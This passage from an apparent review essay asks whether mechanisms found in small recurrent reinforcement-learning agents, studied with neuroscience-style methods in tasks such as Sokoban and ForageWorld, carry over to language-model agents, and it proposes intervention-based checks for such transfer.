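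Transfer from the PPO agent to the DQN agent gave a win rate of 69.5 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent in the opposite direction. The similarity score for the two agents' concepts is symmetric, so it was 0.021 in both directions and could not have predicted this difference. The difference may have arisen because the DQN agent needed more training, and three agents in one game are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the result is a reason not to use a similarity score to decide whether a finding will carry over.

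Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a more direct check on whether two models share a mechanism, which doesn't require anyone to describe the mechanism first. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its performance on the task. Then they ask whether a model's activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other model. If the two models share a mechanism, neither answer should be more common. Their score is

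congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each of the n rounds has two comparisons, one for each model, and s is the number of comparisons in which the model's own variant is at least as close. If this happens in half the comparisons, s/n and congruity are both 1. If it happens in 90 per cent of them, s/n is 1.8 and congruity falls to 0.2.

Sun and Toneva first tried the score on 600 small models with known solutions to a problem about lists of numbers. Average congruity was 0.01 between models that sorted the list and models that counted its entries, and 0.43 between models that sorted in different ways. They then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on choosing the name that completes a sentence. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. On this task, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched the one with 160 million, so a researcher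 could study the smaller model instead.

Evidence like this would justify using one AI agent as a stand-in for another. But to make the variants, a researcher must already know which parts of each model matter for the task. Sun and Toneva's models were also all transformers, the design behind most language models. Comparing a small recurrent network with a language-model agent would be harder, partly because both would have to work on the same problems.

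### Neuroscience as a guide to the search

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for how neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue that neuroscientists have several decades more experience than AI researchers in analyzing networks that nobody designed to be readable. Many of neuroscientists' methods already have counterparts in AI research. Physiologists vary a stimulus and plot a neuron's response, and AI researchers do the same with artificial units. Silencing neurons corresponds to switching off parts of a network, and sparse autoencoders resemble an older technique called sparse coding.

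One example is an image-recognition network in which researchers found units that respond to curves. They measured how each unit's response depended on the curve's orientation and curvature, much as they might for a cell in visual cortex. They then set the weights of a circuit by hand and reproduced the main findings.

The roadmap also gives reasons for doubt. Much of the neuroscientist's toolkit exists to cope with noise and missing neurons, which AI researchers don't have to worry about. Some of the most powerful tools analyse recurrent dynamics, which have no clear equivalent in many popular AI systems. Mineault and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may already have adopted most of the useful ideas. They see more unexplored potential in using AI interpretability methods on brains.

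The agent's resemblance to a monkey matters only for advice about what to look for, such as "look for a running total of evidence". Such advice is easy to test in an agent, so it can be useful even if it is often wrong. The main danger is that a researcher who expects a certain variable will decode it from the units and stop investigating.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, put the approach into practice. They built ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 × 96 squares in which an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. It sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. Food grows scarce where the agent eats, so it has to move between patches and remember where they are. Each new life begins in an unfamiliar landscape. The reward at each step is

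r = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

where each sign is +1 if the quantity is above half its maximum and −1 if it is below. An agent with enough of everything earns 0.5 per step, and one that is short of everything loses 0.3. Because a full stomach earns no more than a fairly full one, the agent has no reason to hoard.

The agent is a recurrent actor-critic with 512 units, trained by PPO. The team analysed it with methods from the study of animals. They divided its paths into phases and found that it first explored in widening loops around its starting point, somewhat like ants and bees, and later moved more directly between patches it knew. A regression on its choices showed that it preferred patches where it had seen more cows (its food), had met fewer predators and had visited more recently. The methods of neuroscience clearly helped here,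 since the reward alone would have revealed none of this. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) say that they had not expected such structured exploration, because the agent got no reward for exploring.

The evidence for planning is weaker. A linear decoder could use the activity of the recurrent units to predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance. The blog post calls this "a strong indicator of planning". But the agent had also been trained to report its current position relative to its starting point. When the researchers removed that training objective, the decoder did no better than chance. The agent did worse in large landscapes, but its patterns of movement hardly changed. Much of its foraging therefore doesn't seem to depend on the information the decoder used.

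A decoder could also predict future positions from a simple habit, such as returning to the starting point at regular intervals. In the Sokoban results, the probe for the agent's own direction predicted that direction well but had little control over it, which shows how misleading prediction can be. A more convincing test would change the decoded destination in the agent's activity and check whether the agent goes there.

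### Are brain-like agents safer or easier to understand?

Mineault and colleagues begin their case for brain-like AI by observing that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore fairly safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. These abilities depend on the brain's architecture and how it learns, so engineers who understood both might be able to build the same abilities into AI. We also have long experience dealing with human-like minds.

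The roadmap discusses the obvious objection that humans aren't especially safe. They fight wars, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, and a faithful copy of a brain would inherit these traits. Mineault and colleagues therefore propose copying only the beneficial properties. That seems sensible, but it requires knowing which features of the brain produce them, which they concede is very difficult to predict.

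The roadmap summarises a more specific proposal from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a smaller part that is mostly fixed by genes and supplies the basic drives. He would work out the drives behind human social and moral instincts, edit them and build them into AI. He thinks the learned part of an adult brain is too complicated to be worth decoding directly. If he is right, the cortical neurons of a trained monkey are the wrong place to look for what makes a brain safe.

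The actor-critic networks are a poor test of his idea too, because they leave out nearly everything he considers important. Their reward is typically a fixed number for a correct answer. According to Mineault and colleagues, an animal's rewards come from many drives, weaken as the animal is satisfied, and change over its life. ForageWorld's reward is slightly closer to an animal's, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not use it to test whether such agents are safer.

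A match between a network and the brain in one property is not evidence about an unrelated property. A network could reproduce the ramping activity of the parietal cortex perfectly and have no tendency to cooperate. To show that brain-likeness makes agents safer, researchers would have to train agents that vary in brain-likeness and compare their behavior in situations where safety is at stake.

Making an agent more like a brain may not make it easier to understand, since researchers turned to artificial networks partly because brains are so hard to study. Particular features of brains may still help. Mineault and colleagues recommend networks that are modular or have few connections, and results from ForageWorld provide some support. Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed about 90 per cent of the agent's connections to approximate the sparseness of real brains. The agent performed about as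 well as before, and its position became somewhat easier to decode, though pruning hurt performance when the network had only 128 units. The benefit comes from having fewer connections, so an engineer could test for it in any network, whether or not the network resembles a brain.

### How language-model agents differ

Many AI agents now in use are language models that write code, search the web or operate software. They differ from the small actor-critics in almost every respect that could affect their mechanisms.

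| | Small recurrent actor-critic | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One or a few recurrent layers, often with 50 to 1,000 units | Usually a transformer with billions of weights |
| Before reward training | Usually random weights | Pretraining on an enormous amount of text |
| Role of reward | Usually the main source of everything it learns | Adjusts a model that already has many abilities |
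| Critic | Always present during training | Present in some training methods and absent in others |
| Memory | Activity that recurrent units carry forward | Mainly the text so far, sometimes with notes or files |
| Tasks | One, or a few related ones | Many, including some it never trained on |

Pretraining is probably the biggest obstacle to carrying findings over. When a network starts from random weights and learns only from reward, any mechanism inside it must have come from that training. A language model that is also trained with reward may have already acquired a similar mechanism from text, or may solve the task with something it learned for another purpose.

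Some methods for training language models also do without a critic. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, for instance, describes training on Sokoban with a method called DAPO. DAPO makes the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the successful attempt gets a score of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training then makes the moves in the successful attempt more likely. The group's average replaces the critic's prediction, so this procedure doesn't require the model to predict its own reward. Findings about the critic, such as its resemblance to a confidence signal, may therefore not apply to such a model.

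The experiment shows how much the mix of tasks can matter. Training on ordinary Sokoban alone made the model worse over time. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that training went better when half of the puzzles counted as solved only if the model finished within two moves of the minimum.

Recurrent networks and transformers also handle memory differently. A recurrent network that weighs evidence has to carry a summary of it forward because it can't revisit earlier inputs. A transformer can look back at earlier text when it answers, so it may never need a running total. It can also use many layers to do within one step what a recurrent network spreads over several. In Sokoban, according to *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), recurrent agents did best with two to four layers, while agents without recurrence benefited from more. A researcher may therefore have to look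 for the same computation across steps in a recurrent agent and across layers in a transformer.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan think their analyses could extend to transformers, because the analyses need only internal activity that changes over time. This is plausible for decoding and studying behaviour, but less so for finding resting points, since Mineault and colleagues point out that transformers have no natural description as a system moving through a space of states. Resting points would be easier to find in newer recurrent designs, such as state-space models.

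A language-model agent can also write its plan down. *DCAS* (2026) describes coding agents that train on examples of planning followed by execution. The benefit of planning carried over to other scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), including some the model had not trained with. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general planning skill. But this evidence comes from performance, and a written plan differs from activity in a Sokoban network. To test whether the agent follows its written plan, a researcher could edit the text and watch what the agent does.

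### What to check in the target agent

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a mechanism found in a model can only suggest hypotheses about anything outside the model. The model may have reached its results by a different route, so researchers need independent evidence from the other domain. Hu and colleagues are writing about scientific subjects such as biology, but their reasoning applies equally well to a second AI agent.

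They also distinguish questions that researchers often confuse. One is whether a system uses the information that a decoder finds in it. Another is what a part does, which is harder to answer than whether the system needs it. If researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird stops singing properly, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. Sudden silencing exaggerates the region's role because it also disrupts other circuits. In language models, switching off a part can instead understate its role, because later parts sometimes compensate.

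For the findings about small actor-critics, the checks could look like this:

| Finding in the small network | Agents it might carry over to | Check in the target agent |
|---|---|---|
| A running total of evidence | Agents that must act on noisy evidence they can't look back at | Change the total and see whether the choice changes, including on trials where the strongest sample points the other way |
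| A critic output that tracks confidence | Agents trained with a critic | See whether the signal predicts errors, then whether changing it in layers shared with the actor makes the agent choose a safe option |
| Learning through activity while the weights stay fixed | Agents that adapt within an episode or a conversation | Freeze the weights, change the stored value of one option and see whether later choices shift |
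| A plan that grows from both ends | Agents that solve spatial puzzles | Redirect the plan and see whether the moves follow, then block its growth from one end |

The third finding is perhaps the most likely to carry over to language-model agents, since they often adapt to new information without changing their weights. But they may do so by using earlier text, whereas Wang and colleagues' network relied on a value stored in its recurrent units. To distinguish the two, a researcher could delete the record of past rewards from the text halfway through and keep only the model's summary of it.

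An algorithm is also more likely to carry over than a set of units. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models of different sizes used much the same algorithm but carried it out with different components. The Sokoban network has a unit for each direction on every square, which suits an architecture laid out like the board. A language model trained on Sokoban would probably store any plan in another form. Researchers already train both kinds of agent on this game, so they could give both the same puzzles, look for a plan in the language model's activity, and test whether that plan also grows from the boxes and the targets.
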